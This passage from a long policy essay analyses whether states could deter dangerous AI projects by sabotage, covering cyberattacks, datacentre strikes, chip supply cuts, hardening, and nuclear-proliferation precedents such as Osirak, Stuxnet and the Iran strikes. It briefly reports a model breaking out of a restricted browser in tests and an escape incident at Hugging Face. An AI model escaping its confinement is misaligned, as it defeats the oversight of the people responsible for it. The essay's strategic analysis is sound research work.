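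Attacks that destroy equipment do more lasting damage, but they rarely reach all of it. MIRI cites Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged machines at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010 and that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel. It probably affected only 11 per cent of the machines it could have affected. AI chips are spread across many sites, differ in design and belong to different companies. An operator who notices an attack can also cut the power. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides carried on more slowly. He admits the sample is small.

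Sabotage could also work by damaging a rival's trust in its own AI. Delaney suggests that China might hide flaws in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to use the model for military purposes, and a decisive advantage would have to come from military use. Restoring a saved copy wouldn't help if nobody knew when the tampering had begun.

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a country can rebuild a bombed datacentre or move the training elsewhere. The delay depends mainly on whether new chips keep arriving. Suppose a country has 100 units of AI chips and its stock triples every year, so that it adds 200 units in the first year and 600 in the second. An attack today could remove 90 per cent of the installed chips, 90 per cent of all later deliveries, or both.

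| Attack | Stock today | After 1 year | After 2 years | Delay to a project that needs 100 units | Delay to a project that needs 300 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 300 | 900 | – | – |
| Installed chips | 10 | 210 | 810 | 7 months | 3 months |
| New deliveries | 100 | 120 | 180 | none | 21 months |
| Both | 10 | 30 | 90 | 25 months | 25 months |

In this example, destroying nine-tenths of a country's AI chips delays it by only a few months, because most of the chips it will have next year don't exist yet. The example favors the defender by assuming that investors keep paying and construction stays on schedule after a bombing. But it also leaves out two ways the defender could reduce the delay. First, an alarmed government could give the leading company all of the country's chips. If that company normally had a fifth of them, it would have 60 units after a year without an attack,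 but could have all 210 after an attack on installed chips. Second, the defender could improve its training methods. If they became three times as efficient each year, the longest delay in the table would fall from 25 months to about 13.

The attacker would therefore do better to cut off the supply of new chips. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could block the supply chains for the best AI hardware for months or years. To cut off TSMC, China would have to blockade or attack Taiwan, and would lose the Nvidia chips that its own companies buy. The attacker would also have to act early, when it has the least evidence that the project is dangerous, because cutting deliveries does nothing to a project that already has all the chips it needs.

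The number of targets is a further obstacle. Mazarr writes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that the work is concentrated, and that the leading projects' datacentres are too large and hot to put underground easily. These claims can both be true, because a few strikes might halt a particular training run, but an attacker would have to hit far more sites to hold back a whole country's AI industry, and keep hitting new ones as they opened.

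Some progress, such as early work on new training methods, needs very little equipment, and attacking a datacentre cannot undo a discovery. Hendrycks and Khoja answer only part of this objection by noting that leading models still need billions of dollars' worth of hardware. As methods improve, fewer and fewer dangerous models will need that much hardware.

The evidence favours MIRI's view that sabotage delays AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja say a delay is enough, because they want MAIM to last only until states can agree on something more stable. The value of a delay depends on what the attacker fears. If it fears domination by a rival that is six months ahead, setting the rival back a year puts it six months behind and removes that threat. But the attacker is now ahead, and the rival has the same reason to sabotage it. If the attacker fears that humans will lose control of AI, a delay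 helps only if someone uses the time to make AI safer, and a government that has just been attacked may well put speed first.

### Why obey a threat that only takes the project away?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND critique by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), raises a problem that would remain even if sabotage worked well. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote it, a state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or carries on until a rival destroys it, but carrying on at least gives it a chance of success.

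The comparison from the first section shows how serious this is. Let B be the value of success, p the chance of succeeding despite sabotage, K the money wasted if the project fails and A the value of complying. To keep the sum simple, the state spends K whatever happens. With no punishment beyond the sabotage itself, the state holds back only if

pB − K < A

Suppose B is 1,000 and K is 50. If complying means giving up everything, A is zero, and the state holds back only if p is below 5 per cent, so sabotage would have to work more than 95 per cent of the time. From the evidence so far, no form of sabotage short of war has been nearly that reliable.

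Hendrycks and Khoja sensibly suggest threatening only the riskiest kinds of development, above all an automated research loop. A state that complied could keep building and selling ordinary AI. If that were worth 300, the state would hold back whenever p was below 35 per cent, so sabotage would have to work only 65 per cent of the time. This requires the target to know which projects are exempt and to trust its rival to leave them alone, which is difficult if the line is vague.

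The deterring state could also threaten punishment, such as sanctions or attacks on other assets. If the target expected to lose a further 200 this way, a success rate of 45 per cent would be enough. MIRI expects states to move towards such threats. Strategists tend to regard credible denial as more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. But if sabotage can't come close to guaranteeing failure, the deterring state has to go beyond denial and threaten harm outside the AI project, and each such threat carries a greater risk of war.

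MIRI also suggests that these calculations may be too pessimistic, because governments often dislike risk. Leaders may avoid a project that will probably fail at enormous cost, even if the possible prize seems to justify it. But leaders who believe their country's survival is at stake may take risks they would normally refuse.

### Hiding, hardening and theft

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that states could always tell who was behind an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they don't need to, since the prospect of sabotage discourages a project whoever is responsible for the sabotage. This is correct for deterrence by denial. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, limited attacks to signal that a line has been crossed, and a signal is of little use if the target doesn't know who sent it. A company whose training run fails for no obvious reason may blame its own engineers and start again.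 Punishment depends even more on attribution, because the target has to know what it is being punished for and by whom.

A state could also protect its projects by putting datacentres underground, spreading training over many sites, or keeping spare capacity. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States does all it can to withstand sabotage, conceals its progress, and promises massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear lines. The defender who commented on their article concedes that a threat of all-out retaliation could protect a project as well as physical fortification would.

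Hendrycks and Khoja argue that hardening takes so much time and money that a state doing it would fall behind in the race, which already counts as a partial success for deterrence. They also argue that if a rival buried its datacentres and refused to talk even after limited attacks, other states would have good evidence of its intentions and could justify stronger measures.

The first point is persuasive for now, since dispersing or burying a project of 100,000 chips would take years. The second is weaker, because governments have many innocent reasons to protect AI. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) reports that the US government doesn't formally recognise the AI sector as critical infrastructure, so the sector lacks the protection standards and information-sharing that its importance calls for. Any government that depended on AI would want to fix this, but the fix would look to Beijing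 much like preparation for a bid for dominance.

Several RAND researchers go further and recommend hardening as the way to keep the peace. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure so that nobody could expect to gain from a first strike. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for an AI industry that could survive an attack. These researchers and MAIM's proponents disagree about what rivals fear more. Hardening calms rivals if they mainly fear an attack on their own projects, but if they mainly fear that the other side will reach superintelligence first, it removes their last means of preventing that.

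Sabotage has to come before training ends, because the owner of a finished model can store copies in too many places for any attack to reach them all. Theft can still work afterwards. A rival that steals the model shares the advantage and has less reason to attack, which is why the commenter counts theft as a form of sabotage. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer human-level AI if China builds it first. Doing so would ease the fear of domination, but if nobody can control the model, a second copy in another country increases the danger.

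### What better AI hackers change

Most of these arguments date from 2025, when AI was worse at hacking than it is now. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it could no longer rule out "critical" hacking ability in one of its models. GPT-6 Astra received that rating in September. According to *What Big Tech refused to learn from Bob and Alice* (The New Indian Express), the rating means that the model can break into a well-defended system without a human directing each stage. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke out of a restricted web browser.

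In the short run, using AI to find software flaws probably helps the attacker. Stuxnet is believed to have taken skilled teams years to build, and a state could expect to use such a weapon only once or twice before its target fixed the flaws it exploited. If AI can keep finding new flaws, a state could attack repeatedly, as it must if cyber sabotage is to cause long delays. The defences are also poorly organised. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds a significant gap in American strategy for deterring the theft or sabotage of AI systems. It recommends commitments to specific responses, such as sanctions, with a detailed, mostly secret policy and a vaguer public one.

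Over time, the advantage may shift to the defender. A company can use its best model to find and fix flaws in its own systems before anyone else does. The country with the most advanced AI project would usually also have the best hacking model, so a follower trying to sabotage the leader would be attacking with a weaker one. This is a problem for MAIM, which needs the follower's threat to be strongest just when the leader is about to pull away.

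Incidents like the one at Hugging Face could also make it easier for a state to pass off a covert attack as an escape from a test, and for its rival to mistake a real escape for an attack.

*Against racing to AGI* considers what happens if AI-driven monitoring becomes good enough to defeat all covert sabotage and cyberattacks. Without these less escalatory options, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes alone, which the paper calls dangerously unstable.

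## What nuclear history shows

Mutual assured destruction was the Cold War condition in which the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Mutual assured AI malfunction resembles it less than the name suggests. Mutual assured destruction discouraged both countries from using weapons they already had, whereas a red line on AI training would be meant to stop a country from acquiring something new. Governments have also used threats, sabotage and bombing to try to stop rivals from acquiring nuclear weapons, and those attempts are the closer precedent.

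### Using a weapon and acquiring one

From the 1960s both superpowers kept part of their nuclear forces in submarines and hardened silos, so that enough would survive any first strike to destroy the attacker's cities.

| | Mutual assured destruction | A line on AI training |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat deters | Firing nuclear weapons | Building a more capable AI |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the training run ends |
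| How visible the breach is | Obvious once a warhead explodes | Often unclear for weeks or months |
| What the response destroys | The attacker's society | A project, or the datacentres it uses |
| What the threat depends on | Weapons that can survive an attack | Projects that can't |

The larger a punishment is, the less likely it has to be in order to deter. In the comparison from the first section, deterrence holds when pB − qC is less than A. Suppose a first strike would be sure to succeed and bring a benefit B of 1,000, complying is worth zero, and retaliation would bring a loss C of 100,000. Any chance of retaliation above 1 per cent would then deter the strike. In the earlier example, where the threat was only to take the project away, sabotage had to work more than 95 per cent of the time. Nuclear deterrence could therefore work despite a lot of doubt about whether a president would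 retaliate, but a threat of sabotage can tolerate very little doubt.

The United States and the Soviet Union spent heavily on protecting their nuclear weapons, and most strategists thought this made both sides safer, because neither had to fire first for fear of losing its whole arsenal. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, protecting AI projects makes both sides less safe, because the threat of attack would no longer deter a state whose project could survive one.

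Mutual assured destruction also didn't stop the United States or the Soviet Union from building more weapons. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945. It proposed international control, which the Soviet Union rejected, and it didn't attack when the Soviet Union built its own bomb. By the mid-1980s the two countries had more than 60,000 warheads between them.

### The record of stopping nuclear programmes

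According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, states have attacked the nuclear facilities of countries without nuclear weapons more than a dozen times since 1941. Most of these attacks came during wars that had begun for other reasons. The table covers the main peacetime cases, two crises in which the United States held back, and the recent attacks on Iran.

| Target | The line | The action | Effect on the programme | What the target did next |
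|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | No Chinese bomb, though Washington never announced this as a limit | The United States planned attacks but made none | None (planners hoped for four or five years) | Tested a bomb in October 1964 |
| Iraq, 1981 | No bomb for Israel's enemies, announced after the raid | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Disputed | Started a larger, secret programme |
| Syria, 2007 | The same Israeli policy | Israel bombed a reactor at al-Kibar | Syria never rebuilt it | Demolished the ruins and denied everything |
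| Iran, around 2010 | The UN Security Council had told Iran to stop enriching uranium | Stuxnet damaged its machines | Estimates run from almost nothing to two years | Replaced them and built up its own hackers |
| North Korea, 1994–2006 | No North Korean bomb | The United States considered an attack, then made a deal | The deal froze plutonium production for eight years | Left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb |
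| Iran, 2025–26 | No bomb, and later no enrichment | Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites | Added three to nine months to the time needed for a bomb | Shut inspectors out of the bombed sites |

### China: a strike on the wrong target

President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct the US debate over whether to attack China's nuclear programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff drew up a plan for a conventional air attack, but it needed so many flights that they suggested studying a nuclear one. Kennedy discussed a commando raid with the son of Taiwan's leader, and asked whether planes could get 300 to 500 men to the nuclear site at Baotou without being shot down.

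Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, examined the options in a study he finished in April 1964. He thought an attack might delay China's nuclear programme by four or five years, but that China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences. He also warned that the United States might not know where all the targets were, and that China could retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia. He saw little to gain from an attack, because he did not expect a few Chinese bombs to change the balance of power.

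American officials hoped the Soviet Union would share the risk of acting against China's nuclear program, but Khrushchev refused in July 1963 and his ambassador showed no interest in September 1964. That month President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' view that a Chinese test was better than an unprovoked American attack. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

An attack might well have missed what mattered. American analysts assumed that China would use plutonium, and they thought a reactor at Baotou was producing it. Baotou was a fuel plant, and the bomb contained enriched uranium. Some or all of that uranium came from a plant at Lanzhou, which Johnson's study had described as perhaps impossible to complete. The day before the test, CIA scientists wrote that it could come at any time, but they settled on a forecast of six to eight months. The analysts had satellite and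 spy-plane photographs of these sites and recognised the buildings as part of a nuclear programme, but they misjudged what went on inside. Working out what goes on inside is also the main difficulty with datacentres.

China then promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and the United States came to accept China's arsenal. This supports the view that governments exaggerate what a rival will do with a new capability. Those who fear superintelligence can fairly reply that a few bombs could not have let China dominate the United States.

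### Iraq and Syria: two raids, two outcomes

Supporters of preventive strikes cite Osirak more than any other case. On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli jets destroyed this French-built research reactor near Baghdad before Iraq had switched it on. The attack took less than two minutes, and Israel lost no aircraft. Israel had tried covert methods first. Reiter describes in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* how Israeli agents blew up the reactor's cores at a French factory in 1979.

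How long the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends partly on how fast the Osirak reactor could have made plutonium. Reiter collects estimates of that rate, and the highest is eight times the lowest. A sophisticated bomb needs about 5 kilograms of plutonium.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
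| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |

The country that felt most threatened made the highest estimate, even though France had designed the reactor and knew it well. All four figures assume that Iraq could have cheated unnoticed. Reiter considers this very unlikely, because Iraq would have had to move highly radioactive rods in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times to make enough plutonium for one bomb. French technicians worked at the site every day, and France could have stopped supplying fuel.

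After the raid, Saddam Hussein released his leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from prison and put him to work on a secret programme. It grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors would keep visiting the ruined reactor, and Soviet advisers taught Iraq to disguise and disperse the programme's buildings.

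Braut-Hegghammer goes further in *Revisiting Osirak*, concluding that the attack triggered a weapons programme that did not exist before. Reiter's evidence is less clear-cut, since one Iraqi scientist recalled Saddam ordering a bomb in December 1979, before the attack, though other Iraqis and former inspectors have questioned that scientist's reliability. Both agree that Iraq tried much harder to build a bomb after the attack.

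Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor may not have brought an Iraqi bomb any closer, even though Iraq tried harder afterwards. Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium, which was more difficult, and it still had no bomb when the United States and its allies attacked in 1991. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, therefore counts the raids on both Osirak and al-Kibar as long delays. But by 1990 Jafar expected to have enough uranium for a bomb in 1993 or 1994. The war over Kuwait and the inspections that followed stopped him, and Israel couldn't have planned on either in 1981. The raid seems to have pushed Iraq from a slow reactor program that foreigners were watching into enrichment work that was harder and went unwatched.

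The Syrian case went better for the attacker. North Korea was helping Syria build a reactor at al-Kibar, and in 2007 Israel's prime minister asked President Bush to bomb it. Bush later wrote that the mission would have been easy, but that attacking a country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel bombed the reactor on its own that September. Syria bulldozed the site and didn't retaliate.

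Israel said nothing officially about the raid until 2018. Its silence let President Assad pretend that Israel had hit an ordinary building and avoid public pressure to respond. A government enforcing a public red line would find it harder to stay silent, because it would want other states to know that it had acted. Syria also depended on foreign help and had no second reactor. Civil war broke out in 2011, so nobody knows whether Syria would have tried again.

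### Delay without bombs

The computer worm Stuxnet destroyed centrifuges, the spinning machines Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran removed about 1,000 of them around the start of 2010. Its engineers apparently blamed faulty parts for a while, which prolonged the damage. American officials later estimated that the worm set Iran back 18 months to two years, but Iran's production of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010, and some outside experts doubt that it lost much time.

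Iran also learned from the attack. American officials blamed Iran for a 2012 operation that wiped some 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company.

The United States got a longer delay in North Korea by paying for it. In 1993, after international inspectors had found irregularities in its nuclear records, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, the defence secretary during the 1994 crisis, later said the United States had been ready to risk war to stop the programme. But Seoul lay within range of North Korean artillery, and Reiter quotes General Gary Luck's warning that if the Americans tried "an Osirak", the North Koreans would "be coming south".

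Instead, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two civilian reactors. The freeze lasted from 1994 until 2002, longer than the delay Johnson had expected from bombing China. But North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment, and the deal collapsed when the United States confronted the North Koreans about it.

President Bush said in 2003 that he would not tolerate nuclear weapons in North Korea. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, he warned it against passing nuclear weapons or material to anyone else. His red line had moved from having nuclear weapons to sharing them, and North Korea was already helping to build a reactor in Syria. North Korea had tested six bombs by the end of 2017.

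### Iran: ten bombs' worth of missing uranium

American presidents had long said that Iran must not have a nuclear weapon. In spring 2025 the Trump administration demanded that Iran also stop all uranium enrichment. This was compellence, because Iran had been enriching uranium openly for almost twenty years. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and American aircraft joined nine days later. A second and much longer war began on 28 February 2026.

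The first campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, according to Mediafax's *Mister în jurul unei instalații nucleare din Iran*, which draws on reporting by Reuters. But it only modestly increased the time Iran would need to build a bomb. US intelligence estimated that time at three to six months before the June attack and about nine months to a year afterwards, Middle East Eye (2026) reports. After two months of bombing in 2026, the estimate had not changed.

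These figures start from the day Iran decides to build a bomb, so they don't mean that Iran would have had one by late 2025. In the attackers' favor, Iran had not shortened the time again in the ten months after the first campaign, but the second campaign added no measurable delay.

A likely reason is that Iran's most valuable product, enriched uranium, is easy to move. Before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, containing about 264 kilograms of uranium-235. By the agency's yardstick of 25 kilograms per bomb, that is enough for about ten bombs. Iran might still have had that much in August 2026, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), though the uranium would need further processing. Saved copies of an AI model are even easier to move.

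The attacks also made the programme harder to monitor. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared the plant at Isfahan to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began first. By November 2026 the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran had not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since the attacks.

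Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, says Iran built its underground sites because of American and Israeli threats. Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff* adds that Tehran sees inspections during the war as a way to gather intelligence for more attacks. Iran has an interest in making these claims and may simply want to hide its uranium. But Iraq made a similar argument in the 1990s, and a state that expects an attack would be foolish to ignore the risk that inspections could help the attacker. Governments that want inspectors in datacentres therefore have a practical reason not to bomb the sites those inspectors visit.

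### When attacks work

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps began collecting such cases after the Syrian raid. Their data include every known occasion since 1941 when a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) finds that states' decisions depended on how threatened they felt, and that fear of retaliation or condemnation did little to deter them. States were more likely to attack or consider attacking when they had fought the target before and when its government was highly authoritarian.

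Fuhrmann's later account of individual cases fits this less well. He writes that the United States refrained from bombing China and North Korea partly because of the military losses it expected. The two findings may be compatible if expected losses matter mainly when they are very high, as they would be between nuclear powers.

A companion study of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 found that peacetime raids caused modest delays. Wartime raids were less effective because the attackers often missed their targets or didn't know where they were. However, there is very little evidence for a general rule about peacetime raids. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) points out that there had been only two by then, both Israeli.

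In the same article they judged an attack on Iran less likely than the press suggested, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought each other directly. The two countries exchanged missile attacks in 2024, and Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites a year later. The researchers' other forecast has held up better. They doubted that bombing would work, because Iran had many sites, might have secret ones, and had the experts to rebuild.

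The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, also by Braut-Hegghammer, suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's program is. A country just starting out may find it too expensive to begin again, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to hurry. By this reasoning, American and Chinese AI projects would be among the worst targets, because both countries have the engineers and money to rebuild, and several companies doing similar work.

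The raids that caused the longest delays came long before the target could have built a bomb. At that stage, the attacker's evidence and legal case are weakest.

None of the states attacked in this 16-case study had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had a small arsenal, but didn't. In 1991 Iraq fired missiles at Israel's reactor at Dimona and missed. Fuhrmann lists no successful attack on the nuclear programme of a nuclear-armed state, so the record contains no example of what the United States and China would be threatening to do to each other.

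### A red line crossed in Syria

In August 2012 President Obama said that moving or using large amounts of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a red line for the United States. He said this would change his calculations but did not explain how. By the following June his government had concluded that Assad's forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale, and it responded by promising the rebels more help. On 21 August 2013 rockets carrying sarin hit the suburbs of Damascus and killed more than 1,400 people, by the American count.

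Obama decided on a limited strike, but after the British parliament voted against taking part, he asked Congress for approval, which it seemed unlikely to give. On 9 September the secretary of state, John Kerry, remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by giving up all his chemical weapons, though Kerry didn't expect him to do so. Russia, Assad's main ally, took up the idea within hours. Five days later the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to eliminate Syria's chemical weapons, and Obama never ordered the strike.

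Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons and materials, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. Bombing could not have achieved this, and hitting the stores might have released the poison. But Syria had kept some sarin. Its forces used it again in April 2017, killing more than 80 people, and this time the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at an airbase.

Critics remember the episode as a bluff, while Obama's defenders point to the 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons that Syria gave up. Both are right. The threat failed to prevent the attack, but it later helped to remove most of the weapons, once Syria had a clear way to avoid punishment and Russia, its ally, could insist that it comply. Neither the United States nor China has a patron that could do the same. Partial success would also achieve less with AI, because a state that gives up most of its chemical weapons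 has fewer to use, while a state that keeps one copy of a forbidden model still has the model.

### The drones that hit Amazon

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones struck two Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a third facility, in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, lost power, and water damage from putting out the fires (Fortune, 2026). Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon.

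Amazon divides each region into "availability zones", separate datacentres that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. The UAE region had three, and the strikes knocked out two at once. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the usual backup plans failed because they were designed for losing one zone at a time. Customers who kept no copy of their systems in another region had nothing to switch to. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports disruption to banking, payments, ride-hailing and food delivery. The US military also uses Amazon's cloud, including for a version of Anthropic's Claude, but didn't disclose whether the attacks had affected it.

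Amazon was still trying to restore full service two days later. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that the company expected a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage.

A few drones can disable buildings that cost far more than the drones, and indirect damage to power and cooling may be enough to disable them. But an outage that a bank's customers would notice within seconds might barely delay a training run if the developer had enough chips elsewhere to resume it.

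The strikes are also a poor guide to peacetime because they came in the middle of a war. American and Israeli forces had killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before, and Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026) describes a retaliatory barrage of drones and missiles against the Gulf states. Hitting an American company's property added little to the danger Iran already faced. In peacetime, the United States would be starting a war if it bombed a datacentre in China, as would China if it bombed one in Virginia.

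## Whether the threat would be believed

A government that has threatened to bomb a datacentre might decide, once the forbidden training run is under way, that it would rather tolerate the run than start a war. Its rival can anticipate this, so the threat deters only if the rival expects the government to still want to attack after the run has begun.

### The choice after a crossing

Game theorists model this as a game with two moves. First, the rival crosses the line or holds back. If it crosses, the enforcer attacks the project or accepts it. Theorists solve the game backwards, starting with the enforcer's move, because the rival bases its choice on the response it expects.

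Four quantities decide what the enforcer does:

- p, the chance that the project brings disaster to the enforcer
- L, the loss the enforcer would suffer in that disaster
- s, the chance that an attack would avert the disaster
- C, the cost of attacking, including any retaliation

(In the first section, p and C described the target's side of the decision and had other meanings.)

If the enforcer accepts the project, its expected loss is p × L. If it attacks, it pays C and still faces a loss of (1 − s) × p × L, because the attack may fail. Attacking is better only when

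s × p × L > C

Suppose s is 0.5, L is 100 and C is 10. If an enforcer puts p at 0.1, the left side is 5, which is less than C, so it accepts the project. An attack would raise its expected loss from 10 to 15. If it puts p at 0.4, the left side is 20 and it attacks, which cuts its expected loss from 40 to 30. The two sides are equal when p is 0.2. A rival that thinks the enforcer's estimate is below 0.2 will ignore the threat, even if the enforcer made it sincerely.

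An enforcer's estimate of p is likely to start low and rise as the project advances. Meanwhile, s falls because the developer saves copies and the work spreads to more places. The table shows these changes for one imaginary project, with L still at 100.

| Stage of the project | p | s | s × p × L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datacentre under construction | 0.05 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Training begins | 0.1 | 0.7 | 7 |
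| Run passes the limit | 0.2 | 0.6 | 12 |
| Model starts to automate AI research | 0.4 | 0.3 | 12 |
| Model finished and copied | 0.7 | 0.05 | 3.5 |

If C is 10, an attack is worthwhile only in the third and fourth stages, so the threat becomes believable late and only briefly. If C is 13, the threat is never believable. Mazarr describes an extreme version of the last stage, in which a state that reaches superintelligence before its rival strikes can use it to prevent the strike. This possibility gives a state strong reason to hurry through the dangerous middle stages.

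The rival also has to guess what the enforcer believes. An enforcer with a good spy might put p at 0.4 while the rival assumes the enforcer knows almost nothing. The rival would then cross the line and be surprised by the attack. The enforcer could avoid this by revealing what it knows, but it might lose the spy by doing so.

Better monitoring makes the threat more believable. In the earlier example of a system watching 200 clusters, an alarm had only a 15 per cent chance of being real. If a real violation had a 40 per cent chance of ending in disaster and s were 0.5, p would be 0.06 after an alarm and the left side would be 3, far too low to justify an attack. Once investigators had narrowed the list to five suspects, an alarm had a 92 per cent chance of being real, which would raise p to about 0.37 and the left side to 18.

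### How likely a disaster is, and how bad

The chance of disaster depends on whether the project will produce a very powerful AI and, if it does, whether that AI will ruin the enforcer. If a government puts the first at 50 per cent and the second at 20 per cent, p is 0.1. Governments are poorly placed to judge the first. Segal notes in *The AI Balance of Power* that the people who understand the models' strengths and weaknesses work mainly at the leading AI companies. An American president would probably have to ask Anthropic or OpenAI what a Chinese project was likely to achieve, and both companies compete with that project.

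Three beliefs have pushed up the estimates in Washington. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how officials came to think that human-level AI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. The first two beliefs raise p, and the third raises both p and L. In its August 2026 report, CNAS is more cautious about the third, arguing that human-level AI would not automatically bring geopolitical power because a state would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, which might not always work.

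In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether AI could lead a state to start a war to stop a rival from overtaking it. Political scientists usually explain such wars by the rising state's inability to make a credible promise. It would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong, so the declining state may prefer to fight now. AGI (human-level AI) could make this problem acute if it greatly changed the balance of power.

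Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that push states towards preventive war and apply them to three scenarios. They conclude that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. The revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks.

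The strike calculation suggests why. A state that already has AGI knows from experience, not just from forecasts, what a second one could do. It might also use its AGI to make an attack more effective and retaliation weaker, which would raise s and lower C. A state trying to prevent a monopoly has none of these advantages.

If this finding is right, it weakens the case for MAIM, which depends on the follower's threat to sabotage the leader. A threat from the leader would be more believable, and the follower would have good reason to fear it. But the finding rests on reasoning about imagined scenarios, and the United States let its nuclear monopoly end in 1949 without attacking the Soviet Union.

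#### Would nuclear weapons still protect a state?

L depends heavily on whether nuclear weapons would still protect a country from a rival with advanced AI. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that they would. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy almost all its weapons at once, or shoot down almost every missile that survived. Nobody can rehearse either task under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, and find other ways to deliver a bomb.

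Fearon accepts that AGI might bring a huge economic lead and much better conventional forces, but argues that the leading state couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more that AGI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons, and help people run campaigns that divide societies.

*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* makes a similar case about cyberwar. Russia had strong reason to use its best cyberweapons against Ukraine, yet no cyberattack has disabled a whole society. AGI might conduct such attacks better than people, but it would have no reliable way into systems physically cut off from the internet.

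Hendrycks and Khoja think a state with sole control of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Their argument depends less on any one weapon, such as a missile shield, than on how fast that state could invent and build new ones. This partly answers Fearon, whose argument requires that the defender have time to respond to each new threat. But it doesn't answer the point about testing. A leader considering a first strike would have to trust an untested system to protect the country's cities, and an AI's assurance that it would work might not be enough.

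If leaders agreed with Fearon and cut L from 100 to 20, even a p of 0.4 would give only 4, and they wouldn't attack. The threat would stop being believable, but it would also be much less necessary. Fearon's argument does less to reduce the other fear, that humans will lose control of the AI. A nuclear arsenal deters a government because the government has cities to lose, and an AI that had escaped human control might not care about losing cities.

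Leaders act on what they believe, whether or not Fearon is right. Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same volume that fear of a disarming strike could lead a state to attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. A government's threat can therefore be believable even when the fear behind it is mistaken. A rival that thinks Washington exaggerates the dangers of Chinese AI should take American threats more seriously than Fearon's analysis would suggest.

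### What an attack could cost

Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with when Israel bombed Osirak, but China and the United States have them, so even a small chance of nuclear war can account for most of C. Suppose a nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000, ten times the loss from domination by a rival, and the other losses from an attack total 10. When s is 0.5, the enforcer attacks only if p is above the figure in the table.

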